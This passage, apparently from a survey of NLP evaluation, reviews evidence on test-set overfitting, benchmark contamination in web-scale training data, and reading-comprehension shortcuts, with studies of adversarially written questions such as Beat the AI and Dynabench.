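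To remove the effect of ageing text, the researchers also pooled all the CoNLL-2003 articles, drew new training, development and test parts of the same sizes at random, and retrained the taggers. A tagger whose design suited only the original test articles should do worse on the new test part. Of the 17 retrained taggers, 15 did better and two did worse. One of the two, XLM-RoBERTa, varied by about nine points between runs, so at least one of its runs probably failed.

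This control has two weaknesses. The original training and test stories come from different months, but the random split mixes them. Its test set therefore has more stories from the same days as its training set, and probably more of the same names, which would raise every model's score and could hide a small amount of overfitting. The researchers also tried only one random split, which they acknowledge may have been an easy one.

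Comparing older and newer taggers partly avoids this problem, because an easier test should help both. The three designs from 2016 gained 2.1 points on the new split, while the later ones, excluding XLM-RoBERTa, gained 1.4 on average. Overfitting could explain this difference, but so could higher-scoring taggers having less room to improve, and three designs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

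Retraining also removes one form of overfitting that the control was meant to detect. If developers ran a system many times and published the best test score, that score is inflated, and the inflation disappears when someone else retrains the same design. Flair's developers reported 93.09, whereas Liu and Ritter's five runs averaged 92.46. Publishing the best run may explain part of that 0.6-point difference, though different training settings could also cause it.

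The NER evidence as a whole shows that most of the progress over two decades was real. It is not precise enough to rule out overfitting of about a point, which could still affect the order of the leading taggers because their scores are often less than a point apart.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Miller and colleagues mention several explanations by other researchers but did not test them. One is based on the paper in which Blum and Hardt described their attack and a defence against it, a leaderboard rule called the Ladder. Under this rule, the organiser reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a wide enough margin, the person with a hundred sets of random answers would learn almost nothing, because the leaderboard would not show which sets scored slightly above 50%.

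Research works a little like this even without the rule. Researchers tend to adopt a method once it clearly beats the best earlier one, and most failed experiments have no influence on later systems. But the resemblance is loose, because researchers often build on gains that may be luck. Card and colleagues found that many claimed improvements were too small for the test to detect reliably. Teams also used SQuAD's development questions freely, with no required margin, and those scores held up too.

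Another explanation is that systems resemble one another. Horia Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that models agree on far more answers than their accuracy alone would suggest, which reduces how much the best one can gain by luck. In the earlier example, the best of a hundred equally good systems gained about three points by luck on a 1,000-question test because the systems' errors were independent. If any two systems differed in correctness on only 10% of the questions, the gain would fall to about 1.8 points.

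The SQuAD 1.1 test set is also large enough, at 9,533 questions, that the best of a hundred independent systems would gain only about one point from luck. The real improvements were much bigger, and many came from language models whose training text nobody had tuned to the SQuAD test.

These explanations concern people who see only test scores, so they don't apply when a model has been trained on the test questions and answers.

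### Test questions in training data

Contamination became a serious concern when developers began training models on large parts of the web, where many benchmarks are freely available. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact contamination, where a test example appears word for word in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where it appears reworded.

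The studies of SQuAD and CoNLL-2003 could not measure this. BERT and similar models were trained on Wikipedia, including the articles behind both the old and new SQuAD questions, so any advantage from training on the passages would have raised both scores and cancelled out. Stanford had also kept the SQuAD test questions secret. Liu and Ritter checked that no language model had been trained on the 2020 articles, but not whether any had been trained on the old test set and its labels. RoBERTa's small gain on the new articles is mild evidence that it had not memorised the old ones.

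*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, predicted that contamination would be frequent but that its effects might be smaller than people feared. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), the GPT-3 researchers flagged more than 90% of the examples in the reading-comprehension datasets SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP as possibly contaminated. GPT-3 scored 6% lower on the unflagged part of SQuAD, but the researchers had flagged 94% of the dataset, so that part was small and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

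### How much of SQuAD is on the web

More recently, researchers have searched the training data itself. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text and used it to look for items from 24 benchmarks. They split each test item into overlapping 50-character strings and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the collection. For reading comprehension, they searched for the passages but not the questions. They took 1,000 items from SQuAD, presumably from its public development set, and 500 from CoQA, whose questions form a conversation about a passage.

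| Text collection | Dirty items, SQuAD | Dirty items, CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| DCLM-baseline (text up to 2022) | 40.1% | 18.4% |
| Web crawl, January 2025 | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Web crawl, February 2025 | 33.0% | 8.8% |

SQuAD had the highest contamination rate of all 24 benchmarks in DCLM-baseline, ahead of the two parts of ARC, a set of science questions, which were at about 32%. SQuAD's rate rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between two crawls made a month apart. Many SQuAD questions share a passage, so a few web pages that reproduce the dataset can change its rate a lot. A developer who adds one more crawl to the training data may therefore turn a nearly clean test into a badly contaminated one without noticing.

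A passage that appears in the training data does less damage than a question that does, however. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may just be a copy of the article, and the system is given the passage anyway. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) also tested only passages, not questions and answers. It compared how predictable a benchmark's passages were to a model with how predictable memorised text and unseen text were. GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA all showed signs of having memorised passages from SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and BoolQ.

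In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the 97 million documents used to train nanochat, a family of small language models, for answers to SQuAD's 10,570 development questions. A program found documents containing each answer, and a language model checked that they actually answered the question. This method found answers to 70.9% of the questions. The largest models, with 2.2 billion parameters, got at most 16.7% of these questions exactly right without the passage and 72.1% with it. Without the passage, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that occurred in more than 50 documents as for answers that occurred in one to five.

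Most of this is probably ordinary knowledge and not contamination, because a model can learn a fact from an encyclopedia without seeing the test question. But models did better on questions whose answers had appeared in their training data, even when they also had the passage, so their reading-comprehension scores partly reflect memory.

Larger models remember more. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave several models HotpotQA questions without the passages. GPT-4o got 41% exactly right, compared with 69% when it had the passages. As *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) points out, a correct answer without the passage can come from general knowledge, clues in the question or coincidence as well as leakage, so the researchers go too far in treating it as a sign of leakage.

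Fang and colleagues also reworded the questions without changing their meaning. GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 57%, which suggests that the model had relied partly on the original wording. But the effect depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Two of the nine models did better on the reworded questions, and GPT-4o's score on another dataset, 2WikiMQA, did not change.

### How much the scores rise

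Researchers usually estimate how much contamination inflates a score by comparing the score on the whole test with the score on the part they believe is clean. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) does this using overlaps of eight consecutive words, with a separate cut-off for each benchmark, chosen to make the estimated gain as large as possible. The paper reports no gain for SQuAD at any of three model sizes, even though looser cut-offs flagged many of its questions. For QuAC, it counts 99% of the questions as contaminated and estimates gains of 2.4, 11.0 and 6.4 points. Those estimates are very uncertain because only 1% of QuAC was left as the clean part.

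Estimates of how much of SQuAD is contaminated range from none to 94%, partly because they cover different training data and partly because they define contamination differently. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found it surprisingly hard to define which examples count as contaminated. It compared ways of measuring overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and concluded that contamination may have a much larger effect than developers had recently reported. On the available evidence, SQuAD scores seem only slightly inflated, but nobody can check this for the leading commercial models because their training data are not public.

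The evidence for CoNLL-2003 is weaker. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT reproducing the first examples of the training part, with their labels, when asked for them, beginning with the sentence "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb." Two programming models did the same. People have uploaded the dataset to the code-sharing site GitHub many times. The reproduced lines come from the training part, which taggers are allowed to learn from, but people who upload that part probably tend to upload the test part too. Rueda and colleagues thought it likely that the models they tested had seen CoNLL-2003 before, and said the effect on its scores was still debated.

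Zhan and colleagues also tested their eight models for memorisation. The models scored far lower when given five examples instead of being fine-tuned, which suggests that they could not simply reproduce memorised answers. The researchers then replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a person, and fine-tuned the models again. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points. They did the same with CleanCoNLL, whose finished form is unlikely to be on the web because users have to rebuild it with a script, and got the same result.

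The letter test is weaker evidence against memorisation than the researchers suggest, because a model that had memorised which names in the test set were people could learn from the training examples that "B" means a person and still use its memory. The poor results with five examples are better evidence, but they apply to small models, and larger ones memorise more. Xu and colleagues counted how much of SQuAD is in a large training collection, but no one seems to have published a similar count for the CoNLL-2003 test set.

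### Fresh tests for models trained on the web

Contamination fits the formula at the start of this section because, like tuning to the test results, it raises a system's score on the old test set above what it would get on new questions of the same kind. A fresh test set can therefore reveal it. The three SQuAD entries that had trained on the development questions are a small example.

However, the fresh questions have to be newer than the model's training data. Miller and colleagues put their four test sets (37,691 questions) online in 2020, and Liu and Ritter also published theirs. Any model trained on later web text may have these questions in its training data. Anyone repeating either study on a current model would first have to write or label a new test.

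Keeping the new test private helps, but perhaps not for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even tests with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when developers train a model on the output of another model that has seen the test questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found such examples for at least 76% of the problems in one programming test and all of those in another. The filters that developers use to remove test questions caught very few of these examples, and the best single filter removed 6.5%.

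They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. They estimated that such reworded examples occur naturally at a rate of four in 10,000, and training at that rate still raised scores on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points. The model did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but it had already scored close to chance on that set, so a small improvement might not have shown.

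If reading comprehension behaves in the same way, a comparison like that of Miller and colleagues would miss the problem. A model trained on many reworded SQuAD questions would also do better on new questions written by the same procedure, so its old and new scores would agree. In 2016, every SQuAD system openly trained on questions of the same kind as the test. People now often read a language model's score as a measure of general reading ability without knowing how much it trained on similar questions.

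## Answering correctly without reading

New test questions cannot expose every weakness. Miller and colleagues had crowdworkers write new Wikipedia questions under the same instructions as the originals, so a pattern that gave away answers in the old set probably did so in the new one. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, meaning it lets a system answer correctly without the skill being tested. A system that relies on shortcuts can score well on any number of new questions of the same kind and then fail when the pattern disappears.

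### Two rules that answer a SQuAD question

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SQuAD. The passage is about the 2015 film *Spectre*, and the question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The first sentence begins "In November 2014, Sony Pictures Entertainment was targeted by hackers" and later mentions confidential e-mails. The next two sentences are about production memos and a statement from a film company.

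A program can find the answer by looking for the right type of phrase. The word "when" means the answer should be a date, and the passage contains only one, so the program returns "November 2014" and ignores the other nine words of the question.

The program can also find the answer by matching words. Without common words such as "did" and "the", the question comes down to "hackers", "get", "Sony", "Pictures", "e-mail" and "system". The first sentence contains four of these words and the other sentences seem unrelated, so the program takes the date from the first sentence. This works even in a passage with several dates.

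Neither rule involves understanding what happened. Suppose someone adds a made-up sentence to the passage: "Hackers did get into the Sony Music e-mail system in May 2009." The passage now has two dates, and the new sentence shares five words with the question while the original shares four, so the program answers "May 2009". A person would notice that Sony Music is a different company.

Both rules are useful on SQuAD because of how it was built. Its paragraphs average about 150 words and five sentences, which leaves few possible answers of any one type. Workers could also see the paragraph while writing questions, which made it easy to reuse its words.

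To measure how well type matching works, Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF, a neural network that had once led the SQuAD leaderboard, only the first few words of each development question. BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 with the whole question, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two, and 14.9 with one. Type matching alone therefore solves few SQuAD questions.

Word matching is a much more effective shortcut. In 76.3% of the questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. BiDAF scored 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest. Given only that sentence, it scored 82.8 on the first group, so it did not need the rest of the paragraph.

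They then separated out the questions that neither rule could answer, meaning those on which BiDAF scored zero from the first two words and whose answer lay outside the most similar sentence. These questions made up 15.7% of the set, and BiDAF scored 45.2 on them. Part of that drop comes from the definition, which excludes questions the same network had already answered at least partly from two words.

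For more independent evidence, the researchers read 30 hard and 30 easy SQuAD questions by hand and discarded the faulty ones. Matching words was enough to answer 13 of the remaining 22 easy questions but only 5 of the 23 hard ones, and 11 of the hard ones required outside knowledge. But four of the 30 hard questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the easy ones, so some questions were hard because the answer key was incomplete.

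Some datasets did worse. QAngaroo's questions are database entries with one value left blank, such as Henry VI's country of citizenship. The BiDAF model scored 49.3 when given the whole entry and 47.5 when given only its first word, which names the type of fact.

### The early ceiling on CNN/Daily Mail

Two years earlier, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, had checked how much reading was needed for a far larger dataset, which DeepMind researchers released in 2015. The system reads a news article and finds the name missing from its summary. A program replaced every name with a numbered marker so that systems couldn't use what they already knew about famous people.

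Chen and colleagues read 100 of the CNN questions and sorted them by what a reader would need to do. They also checked how many of each kind two of their own systems got right:

| Kind of question | Questions | Simple classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words next to the gap also appear next to a name in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence in the article says the same in other words | 41 | 32 | 39 |
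| A partial clue points to the answer | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences are necessary | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The program confused who was who when it replaced the names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Only two of the 100 questions required a reader to combine sentences. The classifier used a short list of clues, such as how often a name occurred in the article and whether the words beside it matched those beside the gap. It scored 67.9% on the full CNN test, compared with 63.8% for the best of DeepMind's neural networks. Removing the clue about neighbouring words lowered its development score the most, from 67.1% to 60.5%.

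The last two kinds of question make up a quarter of the sample, and Chen and colleagues thought that people could not reliably answer them. This puts the ceiling on accuracy at about 75%, or 79% if a system guesses right on those questions as often as their network did. Five copies of the network together scored 77.6% on the test. The ceiling could be off by eight or nine points because it is estimated from 100 questions. Still, a dataset with more than a million questions seems to have come close to saturation within about a year.

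### Removing the question or the passage

A simple check for shortcuts is to hide part of the input. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) did this by training systems on altered versions of several datasets. The passage-only version paired each passage with a random question. The question-only version replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them.

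| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (names missing from news stories) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would score about 10% on the Children's Book Test, which offers ten options per question, and roughly 30% on Who-did-What, which offers 3.5 on average. Systems did far better than that on both, even with half of the input missing. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that on Who-did-What the systems had learned facts about particular people, which the numbered markers in the CNN set prevent.

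The most extreme results came from bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks built from short template sentences. On one task, a system that saw only the questions got 91% right, against 93% with the full input. On another, the system did better without the question (60%) than with it (39%). On such tasks, researchers cannot tell from the full-input score alone whether a new design is better at connecting questions to passages.

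Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually well designed. The passage-only score of 14.8 is almost the same as BiDAF's 14.9 when it saw one word of each question, so both experiments indicate that a SQuAD system needs the question. The question-only score is less informative, because a system can hardly mark the right answer in a passage of random words. Neither score can reveal word matching, which uses both the question and the passage but requires little understanding of either. SQuAD can therefore pass this check and still have the shortcut that Sugawara and colleagues measured.

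Researchers still test models with the passage hidden, but correct answers are now harder to interpret. The networks of 2018 learned most of what they knew from the dataset itself, so a correct answer without the passage pointed to a pattern in the questions. Current language models also learn facts from their training text, which probably explains much of what GPT-4o and the nanochat models got right without passages. To find shortcuts in these models, researchers have to change the passage instead of removing it.

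### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to the end of each SQuAD paragraph one sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. They made the sentence in four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes some of the question's words so that it concerns something else. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
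2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other workers throw out any sentence that is still faulty or contradicts the right answer.

This produced up to five versions of the sentence for each question. Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 development questions, first with one version chosen at random and then with whichever version hurt the system most. They also tested people, using the majority answer from three crowdworkers.

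| Paragraph | Average of 16 systems, F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One added sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The most damaging added sentence | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison. The bottom row counts the worst result across five versions of a question, which gives people five chances to make an ordinary slip. In the middle row, the systems lost about 29 points and people lost 3.4.

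When the four systems that Jia and Liang studied closely changed from a right answer to a wrong one, they picked words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The systems were more likely to stay correct when the question shared several words in a row with the original paragraph. Of the questions that one system still answered correctly, 41.5% had four words in a row in common with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

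The added sentences also changed the gap between systems. An ensemble of BiDAF networks led DCR by 10.7 points on the original paragraphs, but by only 1.8 points with a random added sentence. With the most damaging sentence, the ensemble fell 3.6 points behind. Much of its apparent advantage depended on the pattern that the added sentences disrupted.

Training on the altered paragraphs raised BiDAF's score on the most damaging sentences from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a short list of fake answers.

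All sixteen systems are older than BERT, so their scores are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do. The method is still useful because anyone can apply it to a new model and the human scores show that the changed paragraphs are still readable.

### Multi-step questions with one-step answers

Another way to force systems to read is to ask questions that depend on several facts. For HotpotQA, crowd workers wrote questions that draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, the system gets these two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones, called distractors.

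Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a BERT system that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine information across them. It estimated how likely each paragraph was to contain no answer, then answered from the one with the lowest estimate. It scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard at the time.

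One example question is about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. One paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and another says people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can find the name without knowing anything about the reserve.

Min and colleagues also gave 200 such questions to graduate students, with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. The students scored 82.1 F1, against 87.4 for another group that had all ten paragraphs. The researchers then sorted 100 questions by hand. Only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example. In 26, the question contained more information than necessary, such as a long description of the founder of a company that had only one founder. Eight were one-step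 questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers in the key.

But on HotpotQA questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, the one-paragraph system did no better than chance when the answer depended on both dates.

Better distractors helped less than the researchers had hoped. They replaced the original eight with the paragraphs most likely to mislead their system, chosen from 50 similar ones, and its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on questions with the new kind of distractor, it recovered to 60.1. As BiDAF had with the added sentences, the system adapted to the change, but its design still prevented it from combining facts. *MuSiQue* (2021) instead started from single-step questions and joined those in which one question contains the answer to another. It then kept combinations that a system could not answer without following the links.

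### Writing questions against a model

These experiments found shortcuts after a dataset was already in use. Researchers can also look for them while people write the questions, by rejecting every question that a current model answers correctly. In Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, the researchers did this with paragraphs from SQuAD:

1. A crowdworker reads a paragraph, writes a question and highlights the answer.
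2. A model trained on SQuAD answers the same question.
3. A program compares the two answers by word-level F1. Above 40, the model wins and the worker tries again. The low threshold keeps workers from winning on small differences: if the worker marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the F1 is 80 and the model wins.
4. If the model loses, the question goes into the dataset.
5. For the development and test parts, three other workers answer each question. The researchers discard it unless at least one of them gives the original answer.

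They ran this loop three times, each time with a stronger model, and collected 12,000 questions per round. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question.

| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Questions other workers could answer | Human F1 on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT-Large | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
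| RoBERTa-Large | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

RoBERTa scored above the published human F1 of 91.2 on SQuAD, yet crowdworkers succeeded in 44% of their attempts to write a question it would answer incorrectly. The human scores in the last column are not comparable with 91.2, because each new question has only one answer in its key, but they can be compared with one another. They fall as the model gets stronger. The questions that a stronger model gets wrong are also harder for people, and more of them have disputed answers.

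Writing questions against RoBERTa weakened both SQuAD shortcuts. The longest run of words that a question shares with its paragraph averages two words in these questions, compared with three in SQuAD. Fewer of their answers are dates, names or numbers, which are the easiest to find by type.

### Gains and losses in training

Harder questions might also make better training material. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and tested it on several datasets, including Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches and had no model in the loop. They used only the parts of Natural Questions and DROP that fit SQuAD's format.

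| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written against a weak model helped almost as much on the hardest set as training it on questions written against RoBERTa. The weak-model questions also helped on DROP, though partly because DROP's questions are similar, having been written against BiDAF. The stronger the model that the training questions were written against, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary questions. Combining the questions written against RoBERTa with all of SQuAD removed this loss. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on SQuAD, against 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone, and its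 score on the hardest set rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

Different workers wrote the ordinary SQuAD questions years earlier, so some of the differences in that comparison may come from the people and not from having a model in the loop. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this problem by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model to beat. Models trained on the questions written against a model usually did better on other datasets of that kind, but worse on a varied collection of datasets from other sources.

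Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence against training on such questions alone. The drop on SQuAD in the table above supports the same conclusion, and the result for the combined training set does not conflict with it. Two of the four researchers, Kaushik and Kiela, had worked on Dynabench, a platform where people write questions to fool models, so they had little reason to want this result.

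### Unfairness to the model in the loop

A dataset of questions written to beat a model is biased against that model. BERT's exact-match score is zero on the questions that beat it, because any question it answered correctly was left out. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, it got 18.9% of the test questions exactly right. Those questions had depended on a quirk of one training run rather than a general weakness of BERT.

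Some of the bias remains after retraining, and it can change which model looks better. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, BERT beat RoBERTa by 1.5 points on the questions written against RoBERTa, while RoBERTa beat BERT by 2.9 points on the questions written against BERT.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this more widely with 18 models. They mostly used a cheaper method, in which a program uses a model to remove the easy examples from an existing test set. Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for every system. In smaller experiments on datasets that people had written against a model, that model's score fell more than the others'.

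These datasets can also saturate. RoBERTa, trained on all the data, scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, while people scored 78.5. A model only a few years newer than BiDAF therefore came close to human performance on questions that BiDAF could not answer. On the questions written against RoBERTa itself, RoBERTa still trailed people by 21 points.

### Dynabench

If every such dataset goes out of date, the obvious step is to keep collecting new ones. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website for collecting data in rounds. In each round, people write questions meant to fool the best current models, and other people check the questions that succeed. Researchers then train better models on the results and use them in the next round. The question-answering task began with the *Beat the AI* data, and its second round used a RoBERTa model trained on both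 SQuAD and that data.

Kiela and colleagues measured progress by the validated error rate, the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples people wrote. A falling rate would mean that models had become harder to fool.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
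| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The researchers took these rates as evidence that language processing was far from solved. The rates show that weaknesses were easy to find in 2021, but not how often the models failed on ordinary text, because the writers were trying to make the models fail. The researchers intended this because they thought the worst case mattered more than the average one for systems in critical uses.

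Kiela and colleagues also discussed several objections to their own method. Writers might concentrate on one weakness until the next model had fixed it but lost something learned in an earlier round. Kiela and colleagues therefore proposed testing every model on all the rounds, along with good fixed test sets. To reduce the bias against one model, they proposed putting several different models in the loop together. This helps only if future models share the weaknesses of those already in the loop, which the researchers acknowledged nobody can guarantee.

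Scores from different rounds are not comparable, which makes it hard to track progress. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having developers submit their models instead of their scores. The organisers can then run an old model on new questions, much as Miller and colleagues had done with models submitted for Stanford's secret SQuAD test. *Dynatask* (2022) later added tools for setting up new tasks on the site.

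Cost is harder to avoid. Kiela and colleagues estimated that one checked example cost about $1.00 for ANLI, the dataset that began their first task, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets of the same type. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a confirmed error. The researchers expected costs to rise further as models improved and the work to pass from crowdworkers to trained linguists, but they hoped the datasets would last long enough to justify the price.

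### How many rounds can help

Each round is not guaranteed to make models better. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt analysed the process mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022). In their simplest version, people collect cases that the current model gets wrong, researchers train a new model on them, and the final system is a majority vote of the models so far. The theory allows each new model a small error rate, ε, on its training data.

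One construction from their proofs shows what this allows. Take ε as 10%, and number the cases that cause trouble:

| Model | Cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| A | 1–100 |
| B | 1–10 and 101–190 |
| C | 1–10 and 191–280 |
| Majority vote of A, B and C | 1–10 |

Model B trains on A's 100 failures and gets 90 of them right, which meets the 10% limit, but it fails on 90 cases that A got right. Model C does the same with B's failures. All three models fail on the ten of A's failures that B also gets wrong. On every other case, at most one model is wrong and the other two outvote it, so the vote makes only a tenth as many errors as A.

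Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that the vote can stop improving after three rounds. Wrong or disputed labels weaken the guarantee further, and Bartolo and colleagues found more disputed answers as the model in the loop got stronger. Treating the result of each three-model sequence as a single model in a larger sequence guarantees more progress but takes much more work.

The proofs cover the worst case, and results in practice may be better. In Dynabench's hate-speech task, the researchers retrained one model on all the data collected so far instead of taking a vote. Its error rate fell over the four rounds, and the models from the later rounds were the most accurate on the data from every round. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would have continued.

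## How each new reading-comprehension dataset answered the last

Dynabench adds rounds of questions to one continuing task. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers more often built a new dataset to avoid a fault they saw in existing ones. Six of these datasets show what each change achieved and how long the benefit lasted.

### Questions written without seeing the article

Many of SQuAD's questions could be answered by word matching. To avoid this, Trischler and colleagues had different people write and answer the questions in NewsQA. One group saw only the headline and summary points of a CNN article and wrote questions about what they wanted to know. A second group read the full article and marked the answer, or reported that there was none. If no two of them agreed, a third group picked the best answer or rejected them all. The dataset has 119,633 questions on 12,744 articles.

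One question is "Where is Brittanee Drexel from?" The article mentions the mother of a high-school student from Rochester, New York, and names the student only in the next sentence, so a reader has to connect the two sentences.

To compare NewsQA with SQuAD, the researchers wrote a program that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, with extra weight for rare words. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD's development questions but only 35.4% of NewsQA's. Article length explains only part of this gap, because the program still did clearly better on SQuAD when the researchers joined its paragraphs into texts as long as news articles. The difference looked smaller when they sorted 1,000 questions from each dataset by hand and found that word matching was enough for 32.7% of NewsQA's and 39.8% of SQuAD's.

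The better of two neural networks scored 50.0 F1 on the NewsQA test, and human readers scored 69.4 on a sample of development questions. In 2021, the item-response study described earlier still placed NewsQA among the language benchmarks with the hardest questions. But some of that difficulty comes from unsettled answers, since the workers never agreed on an answer for 4.5% of the questions.

### School exams

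NewsQA answers were still stretches of the article, so a system could find some of them by searching. In *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) objected to this and to the errors that crowdworkers and question-writing programs introduce. They collected questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Teachers had written the questions and four answer options for each, and did not have to use the passage's wording.

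The researchers downloaded 519,878 questions from three public websites and kept 97,687. They removed duplicates, questions that depended on pictures, and questions that did not have exactly four options. One site stored its answers as images, so they ran two text-recognition programs and dropped every answer the programs disagreed on.

One passage is set in England when recipients paid the postage on letters. Alice Brown looks at an envelope and hands it back, telling the mailman she can't afford it. A stranger pays for her, and she then explains that her fiancé had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. One question is why she handed the letter back. A system that matches words would probably choose "she had no money to pay the postage", because that is what Alice said. The right answer is that she already knew what the letter would tell her.

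By the RACE paper's count, 59.2% of the dataset's questions required reasoning beyond matching or paraphrase, compared with 33.9% for NewsQA and 20.5% for SQuAD. Two neural networks scored 43.3% and 44.1% on RACE, where guessing gets about 25%.

The RACE paper compares these scores with a human ceiling of 95%, a score that nobody achieved on the test. Crowdworkers got 73.3% of a 500-question sample right. Lai and colleagues doubted that all of them had read the longer passages carefully, so they checked the questions themselves and judged 94.5% valid, meaning unambiguous and with a correct answer among the options. This figure is an estimate of the highest possible score, although Dzendzik and colleagues list it as Lai and colleagues' human score. By 2023, the best system scored roughly 93%, almost 20 points above the crowdworkers, which left little room for improvement on RACE after about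 six years.

### Questions without an answer

Every question in SQuAD and RACE was guaranteed to have an answer, so a system could pick whatever seemed most related to the question without checking that the text supported it. About 9.5% of NewsQA's questions had no answer, but Trischler and colleagues left these out of their experiments. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang later found that some of these questions could be answered.

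For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph that could not be answered from its text. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw the original SQuAD questions so that they could write similar-looking ones. One paragraph about conservation laws mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it. A worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and gave "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a law from 1940 in the same sentence, as the plausible wrong answer.

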